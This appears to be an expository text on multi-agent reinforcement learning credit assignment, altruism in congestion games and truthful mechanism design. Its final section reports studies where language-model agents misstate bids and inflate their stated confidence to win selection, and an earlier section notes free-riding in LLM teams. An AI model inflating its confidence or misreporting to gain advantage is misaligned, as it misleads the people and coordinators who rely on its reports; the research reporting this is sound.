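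Tests by Devlin, Yliniemi and colleagues (2014), in *Potential-Based Difference Rewards for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, show both the strength of difference rewards and a limit. In the first, 100 agents chose between five sections of a beach, each of which was at its best with seven people. Agents did worst when rewarded for their own section, better with the team reward, and better still with the difference reward. (The maximum total in this problem puts seven agents on each of four sections and crowds the other 72 onto the fifth.)

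The second test resembled the two-robot example. Four agents moved around a grid with four sites, and only the best view of each site counted towards the total. On a small grid, agents rewarded for their own views did as well as those with difference rewards. On a grid 100 squares wide, the agents rewarded for their own views did significantly better. Devlin and colleagues explain that these agents had a clear signal and seldom got in each other's way. Another likely reason is that an agent whose view is worse than a teammate's gets a difference reward of 0 wherever it moves nearby, so it can't tell which moves bring it closer to being useful. When Devlin and colleagues added a small reward for moving away from the centre, where all the agents started, the difference-reward agents improved by up to 196% and did best. Difference rewards help most when agents are likely to interfere with each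 other, but the agents still need to explore.

### Braess' paradox

Such interference arises naturally in road and data networks. Suppose two roads connect two towns. Each has a narrow stretch, where the travel time is 10 times the number of travellers on it, and a wide stretch, where the travel time is 50 plus the number on it. The narrow stretch comes first on one road and last on the other. If six travellers split evenly between the roads, each has a total travel time of 30 + 53 = 83.

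The authorities then build a link between the midpoints, which costs 10 plus the number of travellers on it. It lets people use both narrow stretches and avoid both wide ones. The first traveller to take this route has a cost of 30 + 11 + 40 = 81, a saving of 2, but raises the other travellers' combined cost by 28. A second traveller, from the other road, then switches to save 1. Each of the six now has a cost of 92, and none can reduce it by switching routes while the others stay put. The extra road has made everyone worse off, which is called Braess' paradox.

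The paradox arises because each traveller counts only their own cost. Under a difference reward, the first traveller's switch would count as a loss of 26, the full increase in total cost, so the traveller would stay on the old road.

Wolpert and Tumer tested this idea on simulated data networks in *Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox* (2002). Each router had an agent for each destination, which chose where to send packets next. They compared these agents with an idealised version of the usual method, shortest-path routing. In the idealised version, every router knows the current load on the whole network and sends its own packets by the route that is best for them. The learning agents had less information and used a very crude method. For each option, an agent looked up the most similar past situation and assumed that the same reward would follow. The agents' difference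 reward was also approximate, because it removed all the traffic going to the agent's destination, not just the agent's own.

On a network with the same layout and costs as the road example, the average cost per packet was:

| Traffic load | Shortest path, no link | Shortest path, with link | Learning agents, no link | Learning agents, with link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.50 | 31.00 | 55.56 | 31.00 |
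| 2 | 61.00 | 52.00 | 61.10 | 51.69 |
| 3 | 66.50 | 73.00 | 66.65 | 64.45 |
| 4 | 72.00 | 87.37 | 72.25 | 73.41 |

The link helped both methods in light traffic. At a load of 4, it raised the cost of shortest-path routing by 21% and that of the learning agents by less than 2%. Across the networks tested, which had 5 to 18 routers, the cost of shortest-path routing was up to 32% higher than that of the learning agents.

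In the main experiments, however, a version of the algorithm with full knowledge of the network made some routing decisions, to imitate a better learner. Without this help, the learning agents only matched shortest-path routing on the network in the table and did worse than it on the largest network. The experiments also didn't include a team reward. The routing results are good evidence that routers should take account of the harm they cause others, but the bar and measuring-device tests are better evidence that the difference reward is easier to learn from than the total.

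### Learning how to divide the credit

A designer often can't calculate a difference reward, because it requires information about the state of the whole system. *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* (Sunehag, Lever and colleagues, 2017) proposed letting the system learn how to divide credit for a single team reward among agents that see only their surroundings.

Simpler training methods can fail in two ways. Agents that learn separately receive misleading rewards for things that unseen teammates did. A single learner that controls all the agents can produce a "lazy agent". Once one agent has become useful, a second agent's experiments mostly interfere with it, so the second agent learns to do nothing. In a football team, for example, the weaker player might learn never to shoot.

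A value decomposition network predicts the team's future reward as a sum with one value for each agent:

Q(all observations and actions) ≈ Q₁(agent 1's observations and action) + Q₂(agent 2's observations and action) + …

Training adjusts the values that the agents assign to their actions together, until their sum predicts the team reward. The agents can then act separately, because the sum is highest when each picks the action with its own highest value. This resembles utilitarian addition, but the values estimate how much each agent contributes to one shared goal rather than anyone's welfare.

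Sunehag and colleagues compared the methods on seven two-player maze tasks, such as collecting objects and bringing them back through a narrow corridor. Value decomposition clearly beat both separate learners and a single central learner. In the collecting game, each agent's value rose just before that agent made a delivery, even though the reward went to the whole team. On the hardest version of that game, however, a lazy agent still appeared unless the agents also shared network weights.

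The additive form can fail even on the two-robot problem. Suppose the robots try both sites equally often. When a robot goes to the site worth 10, the total is 10 if the other robot joins it and 14 if not, for an average of 12. When it goes to the site worth 4, the total is 4 if the other robot joins it and 14 if not, for an average of 9. The best-fitting values are therefore higher for the site worth 10, so both robots go there and the total is 10 instead of 14.

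A later method, QMIX, replaces the sum with any formula in which raising one agent's value never lowers the team's. QMIX still can't represent the robots' problem, because the better site for each robot depends on where the other goes. *The price of decentralization in managing engineering systems through multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2026) finds similar limits in maintaining systems with redundancy, where two agents each decide whether to repair a component.

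Adding up values can also make agents too cautious. *A Recipe for Stable Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a game in which one agent chooses between a safe situation and a risky one that gives a higher reward if both agents then coordinate. The extra reward comes from the combination of their actions, so the sum undervalues the risky situation and the agent chooses the safe one.

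Newer methods relax the formula or give more weight to the best joint actions, but training still often ends with a poor joint action. *Breakthrough the Suboptimal Stable Point in Value-Factorization-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains this by examining which joint actions are stable, meaning that training stays there once it arrives. It identifies a different weakness in each of three leading methods: in QPLEX, several inferior joint actions can be stable; in WQMIX, the best joint action is sometimes unstable; and in ResQ, training can find the best joint action and then lose it.

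To address this, they train in rounds. Each round scores a joint action by how much it improves on the previous round's choice and counts anything worse as 0, which removes the incentive to settle on the same choice again. This method outperformed existing ones on predator–prey tasks and on battles in the computer game StarCraft II.

Researchers still use the older methods as standard comparisons, as in *Coordination Matters* (2026), and it remains hard to predict which will perform best. In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for V2X Resource Allocation* (2026), a benchmark about radio communication between vehicles, value decomposition did worse than separate learners with four and eight agents when signal strength fluctuated quickly, but better with sixteen. This result fits the basic argument about noise, since dividing credit should help separate learners more when they have more teammates,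 but it comes from a single benchmark. The most robust methods in that benchmark used PPO, which adjusts an agent's behaviour directly and in small steps.

### Credit in teams of language models

The same problem has recurred in teams of language models, where one model might write a program, another test it and a third correct it before the team receives a single score. This shared reward encourages free-riding, since a model that contributes nothing gets the same reward as the others. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) argues that value decomposition is hard to justify in this setting because the effect of a message depends heavily on context. For example, a detailed criticism might help one model and confuse another.

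Difference rewards avoid that assumption but can require a lot of computation. The most direct method is to change or remove a message, run the rest of the conversation again and compare the scores. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) notes that estimating credit this way takes more computation as the length of the record and the number of messages grow. *The Trace Is the State* (2026) studies when re-running from a decision point gives an unbiased estimate of credit.

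*COSAC* (Deshmukh, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) adapts the aristocrat utility to teams whose members act in a fixed order. An agent's credit is the team's expected reward after its action, minus the expected reward just before it. Suppose a team with a writer and a reviewer has an expected score of 0.60 on a task. The expected score rises to 0.75 after the writer's draft and falls to 0.70 after the reviewer's changes, so the writer's credit is 0.15 and the reviewer's is −0.05. The writer's credit includes any effect the draft has on the score by helping or hindering the reviewer, because the expected score after the draft takes into account everything the reviewer might do next.

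To estimate these numbers, COSAC fits a simple model in which each agent's action adds something to the team reward. It then samples what later agents would probably do and scores those continuations with the model, so it needs no extra real evaluations. Training a central network to learn the value of every combination would be a much larger task, since ten agents with five actions each have nearly ten million joint actions.

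Deshmukh and colleagues first tested COSAC on artificial problems in which they could calculate the correct credit. With 16 agents, its mean squared error was one-thirtieth that of MA-GRPO, a method that gives every agent the team reward. They then trained teams of language models and measured regret, which is the reward lost during training compared with the best possible. COSAC's regret was 17% lower than that of the best comparable method on science questions, and 61% lower than MA-GRPO's on Python programming. Like value decomposition, the additive model misses value that comes from a combination of actions. Deshmukh and colleagues showed in a small game that adding terms for pairs of agents can correct this, although the number of pairs grows quickly with team size.

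### The CleanUp experiment

Poor results from training on the total can look like a fault in the utilitarian aim itself. *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games* (Xu, Braud and colleagues, February 2026) reports a case from CleanUp, a game in which agents earn rewards by picking apples. Apples stop growing if the river becomes too dirty. An agent can clean the river, but this earns it nothing and takes time away from picking.

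Xu and colleagues trained seven agents, each with its own network, to maximise a shared objective. This was either the sum of all the agents' expected rewards or proportional fairness, the logarithmic form of Nash welfare. They measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all agents pick the same number of apples and can't exceed about 0.86 with seven agents.

| Objective | Apples per episode by the end of training | Distribution |
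|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian total | About 40 | Gini coefficient near 0.8; two agents picked apples while the others cleaned or did nothing |
| Proportional fairness | About 120 | Low Gini coefficient; all seven agents picked similar numbers |

The agents trained to maximise the total achieved a third of what the others did. Apples are the only source of reward, and the utilitarian agents could also have used the behaviour that produced about 120 of them. The maximum total is therefore at least about 120, apart from small effects of the discount that training applies to later rewards, and the utilitarian agents failed to learn how to reach it.

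Xu and colleagues explain the failure much as Wolpert and Tumer would. Under the sum, an agent receives reward whenever anyone picks an apple, whatever it is doing, so its reward is a poor measure of its own actions. The agents settled into fixed roles that suited the group badly. Under proportional fairness, the training rule divides each agent's gains by the reward that agent already expects, so an extra apple counts ten times as much for an agent that expects 2 apples as for one that expects 20. Agents that are falling behind therefore have a stronger reason to try something new.

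A second experiment supports this explanation. Xu and colleagues kept the logarithms but varied the weight that each agent gave to the others' rewards relative to its own. With PPO-based training, a weight of 0.7 produced the most apples, and full weight on the others did worst. A weight of 0.2 also reduced the harvest because the agents did too little to coordinate the cleaning. In Hogg and Jennings's firefighting simulation, however, agents that gave equal weight to themselves and others did best. Those agents calculated the effects of their actions on one another, whereas the CleanUp agents had to infer them from a noisy reward.

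The gap may be a different size under other conditions. Xu and colleagues limited episodes to 100 steps to study the advantage of starting near the apples, and trained for 300,000 steps in total. They say that seven agents were too few to make apples truly scarce, and that stronger recent algorithms might improve the utilitarian result. There is also no proof that their PPO-based method for proportional fairness keeps improving or converges.

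They didn't test a difference reward, which would have helped separate the benefit of fairness from the benefit of a clearer signal. It would be harder to calculate here than for the two robots, because cleaning helps apples grow later, and other agents may pick them. A formula that removed only the cleaner's own harvest would give no credit for cleaning.

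## When only some of the agents pursue the common good

No single designer trains all the agents on a road network or on the Internet. A company can program its own cars or servers to maximise total utility, but they share the network with agents that serve other owners. Researchers have used routing games to study whether each cooperative agent helps at least a little. In these games, users choose routes through a network, and traffic on a road can slow as more users take it. The roads can also represent data links or machines that process jobs. Researchers call a user "altruistic" if it tries to minimise everyone's total delay, including its own. In Hogg and Jennings's terms, such a user is balanced rather than selfless.

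### Altruism among many small users

In the simplest models, traffic is like a fluid, and no single user has a noticeable effect. The total traffic is 1, so a flow of ½ means that half the users are on a road. If a road has flow x and delay ℓ(x), a selfish user counts only ℓ(x). An altruistic user counts

ℓ(x) + x · ℓ′(x).

The second term is the delay the user causes others, because ℓ′(x) is the rate at which delay rises with traffic and x is the amount of traffic affected. If ℓ(x) = x, for example, the altruistic cost is 2x. For a very small user, the altruistic cost is the difference reward with its sign reversed. A selfish user who paid a toll equal to the second term would make the same choices as an altruistic one.

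Suppose one unit of traffic can take either a road with a fixed delay of 1 or a road whose delay equals its flow, x. Selfish users all take the second road, because its delay never exceeds 1, and everyone has a delay of 1. Altruistic users also count the delay they add for others, so they stop joining the second road once 2x reaches 1. Half of them are then on each road, and the average delay is ½ × ½ + ½ × 1 = ¾. The average delay is therefore 4/3 times as high when users are selfish. No network whose delays are straight-line functions of traffic has a higher ratio, so 4/3 is the price of anarchy for linear delays.

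If all users are altruistic, they reach the lowest total delay possible on any network, provided that delays rise at a steady or increasing rate. A road with flow x contributes x · ℓ(x) to the total, and adding traffic raises this at the rate ℓ(x) + x · ℓ′(x), which is the altruistic cost. In equilibrium, where no user can lower their cost by switching alone, every route in use has the same altruistic cost and no unused route has a lower one. No small shift of traffic can then reduce the total, and the condition on delays ensures that no larger shift can either.

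Partial altruism also lowers the average delay in the two-road network. Gupta and Banerjee (2019) give a formula for this in *Modeling and Analysis of Heterogeneous Traffic Networks with Anarchists and Socialist Traffic*. If a share a of the users cooperates, the average delay is 1 − a + a² until a reaches ½, and ¾ from then on. The average therefore falls from 1 to 0.91 when 10% of users cooperate, and reaches the optimum when half do. Cooperative users on the fixed road are no worse off than in the selfish outcome, where their delay was also 1.

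### A mixed population that does worse

In *Partial Altruism is Worse than Complete Selfishness in Nonatomic Congestion Games*, Brown (2020) uses three parallel roads to show that altruists can also do harm. In a version with simple numbers, the delay on road 1 equals its flow, while the delays on roads 2 and 3 are fixed at 1 and ½. Half the users are altruistic and may use road 1 or 2. The other half are selfish and may use road 1 or 3. Similar restrictions arise in computing when, for example, one company's agents have no account with a cheap provider.

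| Population | First half of users | Second half of users | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone selfish | Road 1, delay ½ | Road 3, delay ½ | ½ |
| First half altruistic (worst equilibrium) | Road 2, delay 1 | Road 1, delay ½ | ¾ |

In the second row, road 1 has a flow of ½. An altruist who moved there would count a cost of 2 × ½ = 1, the same as on road 2. A selfish user who moved to road 3 would have a delay of ½, the same as on road 1. No one gains by switching, so this is an equilibrium.

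Because both groups are indifferent, there are other equilibria. Road 1 carries a flow of ½ in all of them, but any mixture of the two groups can make up this flow, and the average delay ranges from ½ to ¾. Brown analyses the worst case.

The harm remains even without these ties. If road 2 takes 0.99 and road 3 takes 0.51, the bad arrangement is the only equilibrium, and everyone in it strictly prefers their own road. The average delay is 0.745, compared with 0.51 if everyone is selfish, so altruism makes it 46% longer.

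The altruists wrongly assume that everyone else will stay put. An altruist who leaves road 1 for road 2 accepts an extra delay of ½ and expects to save the remaining users of road 1 a total of ½. Selfish users then move from road 3 to road 1 and take the altruist's place. The sacrifice helps no one, because road 1 is as slow as before and the newcomers' old road was just as fast.

### Brown's bound on the harm

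Brown measures the harm with the perversity index, the total delay in the worst mixed equilibrium divided by the total delay if everyone were selfish. His theorem covers series-parallel networks, which one can build from single roads by repeatedly joining smaller networks end to end or side by side. If delays are polynomials of degree at most p (with no negative coefficients), the largest possible index is

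1 + p × (the share of altruistic users or the share of selfish users, whichever is smaller).

The possible harm is therefore greatest when the population is evenly split, where the index reaches 1 + p/2.

| Altruistic share | Linear delays (p = 1) | Delays of degree 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 | 1.4 |
| 25% | 1.25 | 2 |
| 50% | 1.5 | 3 |
| 75% | 1.25 | 2 |
| 90% | 1.1 | 1.4 |

The formula is fairly simple to explain when altruists are the minority. If delays are polynomials of degree p, the altruistic cost of a road is at most p + 1 times its delay, so an altruist may accept a route up to p + 1 times as slow as the one it avoids, or twice as slow with linear delays, as in the three-road example. Brown uses an earlier result that, on series-parallel networks, the selfish users' combined delay is never higher in the mixture than if everyone were selfish. All the harm therefore falls on the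 altruists, and a small group of them can raise the average delay only a little. When selfish users are the minority, there are too few of them to push a mostly altruistic population far from the optimum.

For linear delays, the maximum of 1.5 exceeds the price of anarchy of 4/3, and the bound stays above 4/3 whenever altruists make up between a third and two thirds of the users. For delays of degree 4, which traffic engineers commonly use, the maximum is 3, against a price of anarchy of about 2.15. Brown's title is based on this comparison. It is between worst cases on different networks, so it doesn't imply that a half-altruistic population usually does worse than a selfish one. In the two-road network, making half the users altruistic was enough to reach the optimum.

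### When altruism is safe

Hill and Brown (2024), in *Altruism Improves Congestion in Series-Parallel Nonatomic Congestion Games*, give conditions under which a larger share of altruists never raises the total delay:

- The network is series-parallel, and delays are polynomials with no negative coefficients.
- Altruistic and selfish users may use all the same routes.
- Users may combine roads into any route that the network physically allows.

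The three-road example violates the equal-access condition. If altruists could use road 3, they would choose it over road 2, and the average delay would stay at ½ until half the users were altruistic. The delay would then fall, reaching the optimum of 7/16 when three quarters of users were altruistic.

A ban on combining certain roads can also cause harm, even if it applies to everyone. Hill and Brown describe a network that carries two units of traffic, where users who take a certain early road are barred from a certain later one. If everyone is selfish, each unit has a delay of 2, for a total of 4. If half the users become altruistic, they can end up on a direct road with a delay of 3, while the selfish users still have a delay of 2, so the total rises to 5. In software, a security rule that stops data from passing between two particular servers could have this effect.

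Most city road networks aren't series-parallel, because cross streets connect one route to another. Yi and Wei (2026), in *Routing Equilibrium in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic Networks with Altruistic Autonomous Agents*, therefore look for conditions that an engineer can check on a particular network. Altruists have no effect if every route takes the same time when empty and all delays rise with the same power of traffic, because altruistic and selfish users then rank the routes identically. For linear delays, Yi and Wei also derive a test for whether a few altruists will do harm. It applies when altruists prefer a route that selfish users avoid, and it compares the extra time the altruists spend there with the change in everyone else's travel time.

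Simulations used a network like the one in Braess' paradox, with a direct road added. With one set of delays on the direct road, total delay generally fell as the share of altruists grew, but with another, it rose until altruists made up about 5% of the traffic. All users could take every route in both versions, so equal access does not guarantee that adding altruists reduces total delay on networks of this kind.

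### Small groups of agents

With a limited number of agents, each one noticeably affects the others, and even a wholly altruistic group can settle into an inefficient equilibrium. In the usual model, each agent minimises (1 − α) times its own delay plus α times the total delay, so α = 0 is selfish and α = 1 is fully altruistic. *The Impact of Altruism on the Efficiency of Atomic Congestion Games* (Caragiannis, Kaklamanis and colleagues, 2010) studies linear delays with the same α for everyone. In this notation, the price of anarchy it derives is (5 + 4α)/(2 + α), which rises from 2.5 for selfish agents to 3 for fully altruistic ones.

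*The Robust Price of Anarchy of Altruistic Games* (Chen, de Keijzer and colleagues, 2011) gives an example with three agents and six machines that reaches this bound. For full altruism, three of the machines are slow, with a delay of twice the number of users, and three are fast, with a delay equal to the number of users. Each agent can do its job in two ways. In the best arrangement, each agent has one slow and one fast machine to itself, so its delay is 2 + 1 = 3 and the total is 9. In the worst, each agent uses two slow machines, sharing each with one other agent, and has a fast machine to itself. Its delay is 4 + 4 + 1 = 9, and the total is 27.

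If one agent leaves the worst arrangement for its better option, its own delay falls from 9 to 8, but the combined delay of the other two rises by 1. The total stays at 27, so a fully altruistic agent has no reason to move. Fully altruistic agents therefore get stuck, as in local search, because the total falls only if more than one of them moves together. A selfish agent would move, the others would then gain by following, and the total would fall to 9.

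Sharing costs can make the problem much worse. Suppose ten agents share an old service that costs 20 a month, when a new one would serve all of them for 1. A selfish agent would switch alone, because its own bill would fall from 2 to 1. But the total would rise from 20 to 21, because the old service has to keep running for the others, so a fully altruistic agent would stay, however expensive the old service was. Chen and colleagues prove that the price of anarchy in such games is n/(1 − α) for n equally altruistic agents, which grows without bound as α approaches 1.

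Altruism does improve the best equilibrium, and when all agents are fully altruistic, the optimum is always one of the equilibria. A designer who can start the agents in a good arrangement, or move several at once, can therefore still benefit. Altruism also helps in the simpler case where each agent chooses one resource, such as a machine for its job, from the same list. The table compares the price of anarchy across settings when delays are linear and agents don't randomise.

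| Setting | All selfish | All fully altruistic |
|---|---|---|
| Very many small users | 4/3 | 1 |
| Limited number of agents, each using combinations of resources | 5/2 | 3 |
| Limited number of agents, each choosing one resource from a shared list | 4/3 | 1 |

For a mixture in the last setting, Chen and colleagues prove a bound of (4 − 2a)/(3 − a), where a is the share of fully altruistic agents. The bound is 1.2 when half are altruistic, and it falls as the share grows. However, *Altruism in Atomic Congestion Games* (Hoefer and Skopalik, 2008) shows that if delays aren't linear, a mixture of selfish and altruistic agents may have no equilibrium even in this setting, in which case some agent always has a reason to switch.

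Agents that care more about others than about themselves do even worse. According to *On Linear Congestion Games with Altruistic Social Context* (Bilò, 2013), the price of anarchy for linear delays then grows without limit as the weight on an agent's own delay approaches zero. If agents care about only some of the others, as they might when several belong to one company, the price of anarchy can reach 17/3, even when no agent puts another's interests above its own.

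### Introducing cooperative agents gradually

A designer who controls all the agents can give every agent the same small weight on others' delays and raise it in steps, instead of converting agents one at a time. *Altruism and Its Impact on the Price of Anarchy* (Chen, de Keijzer and colleagues, 2014) proves that, for very many small users with linear delays, a shared weight of α keeps the price of anarchy to at most 4/(3 + 2α − α²), or about 1.07 when everyone gives others half weight. In the three-road example, the average delay would stay at ½ for any weight that all users shared, but making half the users fully altruistic could raise it to ¾.

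A designer who doesn't own all the agents can convert only some of them, and a small pilot may be a poor guide to a larger rollout. In Yi and Wei's second network, a trial with 5% of the traffic would look like a failure. On the three roads with equal access, a trial with 40% would show no effect, though 75% would reach the optimum. Harm can also appear only after adoption has grown. *Conditions for Altruistic Perversity in Two-Strategy Population Games* (Hill, Brown and Paarporn, 2024) describes a game in which users either cooperate or defect, and altruists can lower total welfare by 20%, but only once they make up about 47% of the population. The equilibrium with this loss is fragile, because the altruists would move away from it after any small disturbance.

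Owners of altruistic agents may also switch them back to selfish behaviour. In the bad three-road equilibrium, an altruistic agent has a delay of 1 and could halve it by becoming selfish and taking road 1. Owners who notice this will probably make the switch, which in this case would undo the damage.

Better coordination among the cooperative agents doesn't solve the problem by itself. Yi and Wei prove that a central controller for the whole altruistic fleet reaches the same equilibria as separate altruists, if delays rise at a steady or increasing rate and the controller treats the selfish traffic as fixed. A controller that predicts how selfish users will respond can do better. In the three-road example, it would predict that selfish users would fill any gap, so it would keep its own agents on road 1. It need never do worse than the all-selfish outcome, because it can always send its agents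 where selfish ones would have gone.

Wang, He and Li (2026), in *When Altruism Meets Autonomy*, model such a controller on a stretch of highway where vehicles joining and leaving cross each other's paths. The controller tells automated vehicles whether to stay in the outer lane or move over, and human drivers respond selfishly. As the share of automated vehicles grows, the total delay never rises, but stays flat over long ranges and falls only at certain thresholds. The controller needs a good model of the human drivers, but a good model isn't always enough. Brown cites a proof that on complex networks with arbitrarily steep delays, any fixed share of selfish traffic can keep the total delay arbitrarily far above the optimum, however the controller routes the rest.

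## Agents that misreport their utility or multiply their identities

A selfish agent can lower the total by misreporting its utility as well as by its actions. Suppose a central solver divides the twelve units of computing time by reported utility and charges nothing. A honestly reports 3 per unit. B, for which a unit is worth 1, claims 4. The solver gives B all twelve units and records a total of 48, while the true total falls from 36 to 12. B gains 12 from the lie and risks nothing. A can respond by claiming 5, and once both agents expect this, the solver can't infer their true utilities from their reports. Honest agents that measure utility on different scales can produce the same numbers, but an agent that lies profits from the distortion and so has a reason to increase it.

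If each agent has to pay what it reports, it has a reason to understate its utility. An honest A would pay $36 for time worth $36 to it and gain nothing. It would do better to report just over $1 per unit, but it doesn't know B's figure, and if it guesses too low it gets no time. *Introduction to Mechanism Design (for Computer Scientists)*, a textbook chapter by Noam Nisan, analyses an auction in which two bidders want one item and each one's value is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. Each does best to bid half its value if the other does, so the item still goes to the bidder who values it more. But each bidder has to know how the other's value is distributed and expect the other to reason the same way.

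### Charging for the loss to others

The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism, named after three economists, removes the need to guess. In its most common form it has three steps:

1. Each agent reports its utility for every outcome.
2. The mechanism chooses the outcome with the largest reported total.
3. Each agent pays the loss it causes the others, which is the largest total they could have had without it, minus the total they get in the chosen outcome.

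If both agents are honest, A gets the twelve units. Without A, B could have had 12 instead of 0, so A pays 12 and keeps a net gain of 24. The table shows what happens when one of them lies.

| Reports per unit (A, B) | Who gets the time | Payment | A's net gain | B's net gain | True total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 1 (both honest) | A | 12 | 24 | 0 | 36 |
| 3 and 4 (B exaggerates) | B | 36 | 0 | −24 | 12 |
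| 2 and 1 (A understates) | A | 12 | 24 | 0 | 36 |
| 0.5 and 1 (A understates further) | B | 6 | 0 | 6 | 12 |

If B exaggerates, it pays 36 for something worth 12 to it, so it loses 24. A's bill depends only on B's report, so understating can't reduce it and can only lose A the time.

In the general case, an agent's net gain is its own true utility, plus the others' reported utilities, minus an amount it can't influence. If the agent is honest, the mechanism picks the outcome that maximises the sum of the first two terms, so no lie can improve its net gain, whatever the others report. Agents can also report whole curves instead of a single rate, as *A Unified Framework for Uniform-Price Resource Allocation Mechanisms* (2026) sets out for one divisible resource.

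The difference reward from multi-agent learning also gives an agent the total minus something it can't change, but it holds the other agents' actions fixed. A's difference reward would be 36, because B holds no units in the chosen outcome. VCG lets B take over the units A leaves, which reduces A's net gain to 24.

### Roberts's theorem

In 1979 Kevin Roberts proved that truthfulness leaves a designer little choice of objective. Nisan's chapter states the conditions: there are at least three options, each of which wins for some set of reports; agents may have any utilities at all over these options; and the mechanism can charge payments. Every truthful mechanism then chooses the option a with the highest value of

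c(a) + w₁v₁(a) + w₂v₂(a) + … + wₙvₙ(a)

where vᵢ(a) is agent i's reported utility, wᵢ is a fixed weight that isn't negative, and c(a) is a fixed bonus for that option. VCG is the case where all the weights are 1 and all the bonuses are 0. Lavi, Mu'Alem and Nisan (2009), in *Two simplified proofs for Roberts' theorem*, give shorter proofs.

To see why other objectives fail, suppose the solver applies max-min to the twelve units. If both agents are honest, A gets 3 units and B gets 9. If B halves its reported rate to 0.5, it looks worse off, and the solver raises its share to about 10.3. No payment would keep B honest both when its true rate is 1 and when it is 0.5. With a true rate of 1, B gains about 1.3 from the larger share, so the mechanism would have to charge at least 1.3 more for that share to deter the lie. But if B's true rate were 0.5, it would gain only about 0.65 from the larger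 share, so at that price it would claim a rate of 1 to get the smaller one.

This is a strong practical argument for adding utilities, because a designer who knows nothing about the agents' preferences and wants honest reports has to maximise some weighted sum. It isn't a moral argument, and like Harsanyi's theorem it doesn't determine the weights. If B's utility has a weight of 4, the truthful mechanism gives B all the time and charges it 9 dollars, although the true total utility is then 12. A mechanism that puts all the weight on one agent is also truthful.

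The theorem also depends heavily on placing no restrictions on agents' utilities. If each agent either wins or loses, and winning is worth some private amount, a rule can be made truthful whenever a higher report never turns a win into a loss, by charging each winner the lowest report that would still have won. Nisan notes that this allows a designer to maximise the minimum utility, or the sum of squared utilities. Maximising the minimum fails in the twelve-unit example because a higher report there brings a smaller share.

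Agents have nothing to gain by lying under the Nash product when they can report only a rate per unit, because it gives A and B six units each whatever they say. But if B can report any function, it can claim that its first five units are worthless, and the Nash product then gives it 8.5. Limits on the size of values can also matter. *Roberts' Theorem with Neutrality* (2010) describes a rule for two agents and three options that is truthful because all values lie between 0 and 1, even though it doesn't maximise any weighted sum. In most problems of interest in computing, agents' private information is more than a single number but still restricted, and Nisan described that range as wide open.

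### Approximate answers

VCG requires computing the true maximum, which is often too hard. *Computationally Feasible VCG Mechanisms* (Nisan and Ronen, 2011) shows what can go wrong when a designer combines VCG payments with a weaker algorithm. Its deliberately crude example is an auction that gives one item to the second-highest bidder at the third-highest price. Alice values the item at $2 million, Bob at $1.7 million and Carol at $1 million. If all three bid honestly, Bob wins and pays $1 million. Alice would therefore want to bid below Bob, who would then want to bid below Alice, and in some plausible cases Carol would win. No bidder has a strategy that is best whatever the others do.

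The greedy algorithm has the same weakness. In the earlier example with two jobs worth 1 each, it can give A the first machine, although A's job could run on either machine and B's only on the first. A then pays 1 for the loss to B and gains nothing overall. If A instead falsely claims that its job runs only on the second machine, both jobs run, which raises the total from 1 to 2, and A pays nothing and gains 1.

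Nisan and Ronen explain that with VCG payments, an agent's only reason to lie is to help the algorithm find a better outcome. This can still cause problems, because several agents may try to help at once, each guessing what the others will report. The problem affects nearly every practical algorithm for auctioning several items. Nisan and Ronen prove that a truthful mechanism of this type that falls short of the maximum total utility must sometimes withhold an item from the only agent that wants it. One truthful option is to consider only a few outcomes and choose the exact best of them, for instance by selling all the items as one bundle. With ten agents, this might achieve only a tenth of the maximum.

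They suggest a "second chance" mechanism instead. Each agent reports its utilities and may also submit a short program that proposes other inputs for the algorithm. The mechanism runs the algorithm on the reports and on each proposal, then keeps the outcome with the highest total reported utility. A could then report honestly and propose that the algorithm treat its job as one for the second machine. The guarantee is weaker than VCG's, because honesty is best only as far as the agent knows. An agent that knows of a useful lie can submit it as a proposal instead of lying, but there may be other useful lies it has overlooked.

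### Payments that don't balance

In the computing-time example, A's 12 dollars go to the operator. Giving them to B to compensate it for getting no time would create an incentive for B to overstate its rate, because reporting a rate just under 3 would raise A's payment to almost 36 dollars.

If B owns the units, VCG pays out more than it collects. A pays 12 dollars, the value of the time to B, and B receives 36, the value of the time to A, so someone else has to supply the other 24. Nisan's chapter shows that this subsidy is unavoidable if the mechanism is truthful, always maximises total utility and makes no payments when there is no trade. Endriss and colleagues' result on trading needed no subsidy, but only because they assumed that agents wouldn't understate their interest.

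VCG also runs a deficit on shared purchases. Suppose a server costs 10 dollars and is worth 8 to one agent and 6 to another. Their combined value of 14 dollars exceeds the cost, so VCG buys the server. The first agent pays 10 − 6 = 4 dollars and the second pays 10 − 8 = 2, which leaves 4 dollars of the cost uncovered.

Many systems have no payments. A hospital's scheduling agents, for example, can't sensibly charge one another for the use of a scanner. By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, if such a system has at least three options, agents may rank them in any order, and every option can win, then the only truthful rule is to let one fixed agent decide. A designer without payments therefore has to know something about the agents' preferences or check their claims.

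### Whether language models report honestly

The theorems describe agents that find their own best report, but agents built on language models don't always do so. Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, ran a VCG-style auction for a single item 30 times with each of two models. One model bid its exact value every time, while the other did so in only 3.3% of trials, though it usually came close. The item still went to the agent that valued it most in every trial, but such errors could give it to the wrong agent when two agents' values are nearly equal.

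*Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino, 2026) studies procedures that pair participants by their stated preferences, without payments. Language models reported truthfully much more often than human subjects had in comparable procedures. But the models' honesty didn't consistently follow the theory, since a procedure guaranteed to reward honesty did not always produce more of it than one without that guarantee.

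Clear incentives to exaggerate affect the confidence that agents report. *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied groups of six agents in which a coordinator used only the two contributions with the highest stated confidence. The researchers fixed each agent's answer, then asked the model to state its confidence under different payoff rules. When selection was rewarded, stated confidence rose by 0.218 on a scale from 0 to 1, and 95.8% of eligible agents crossed the cutoff for selection.

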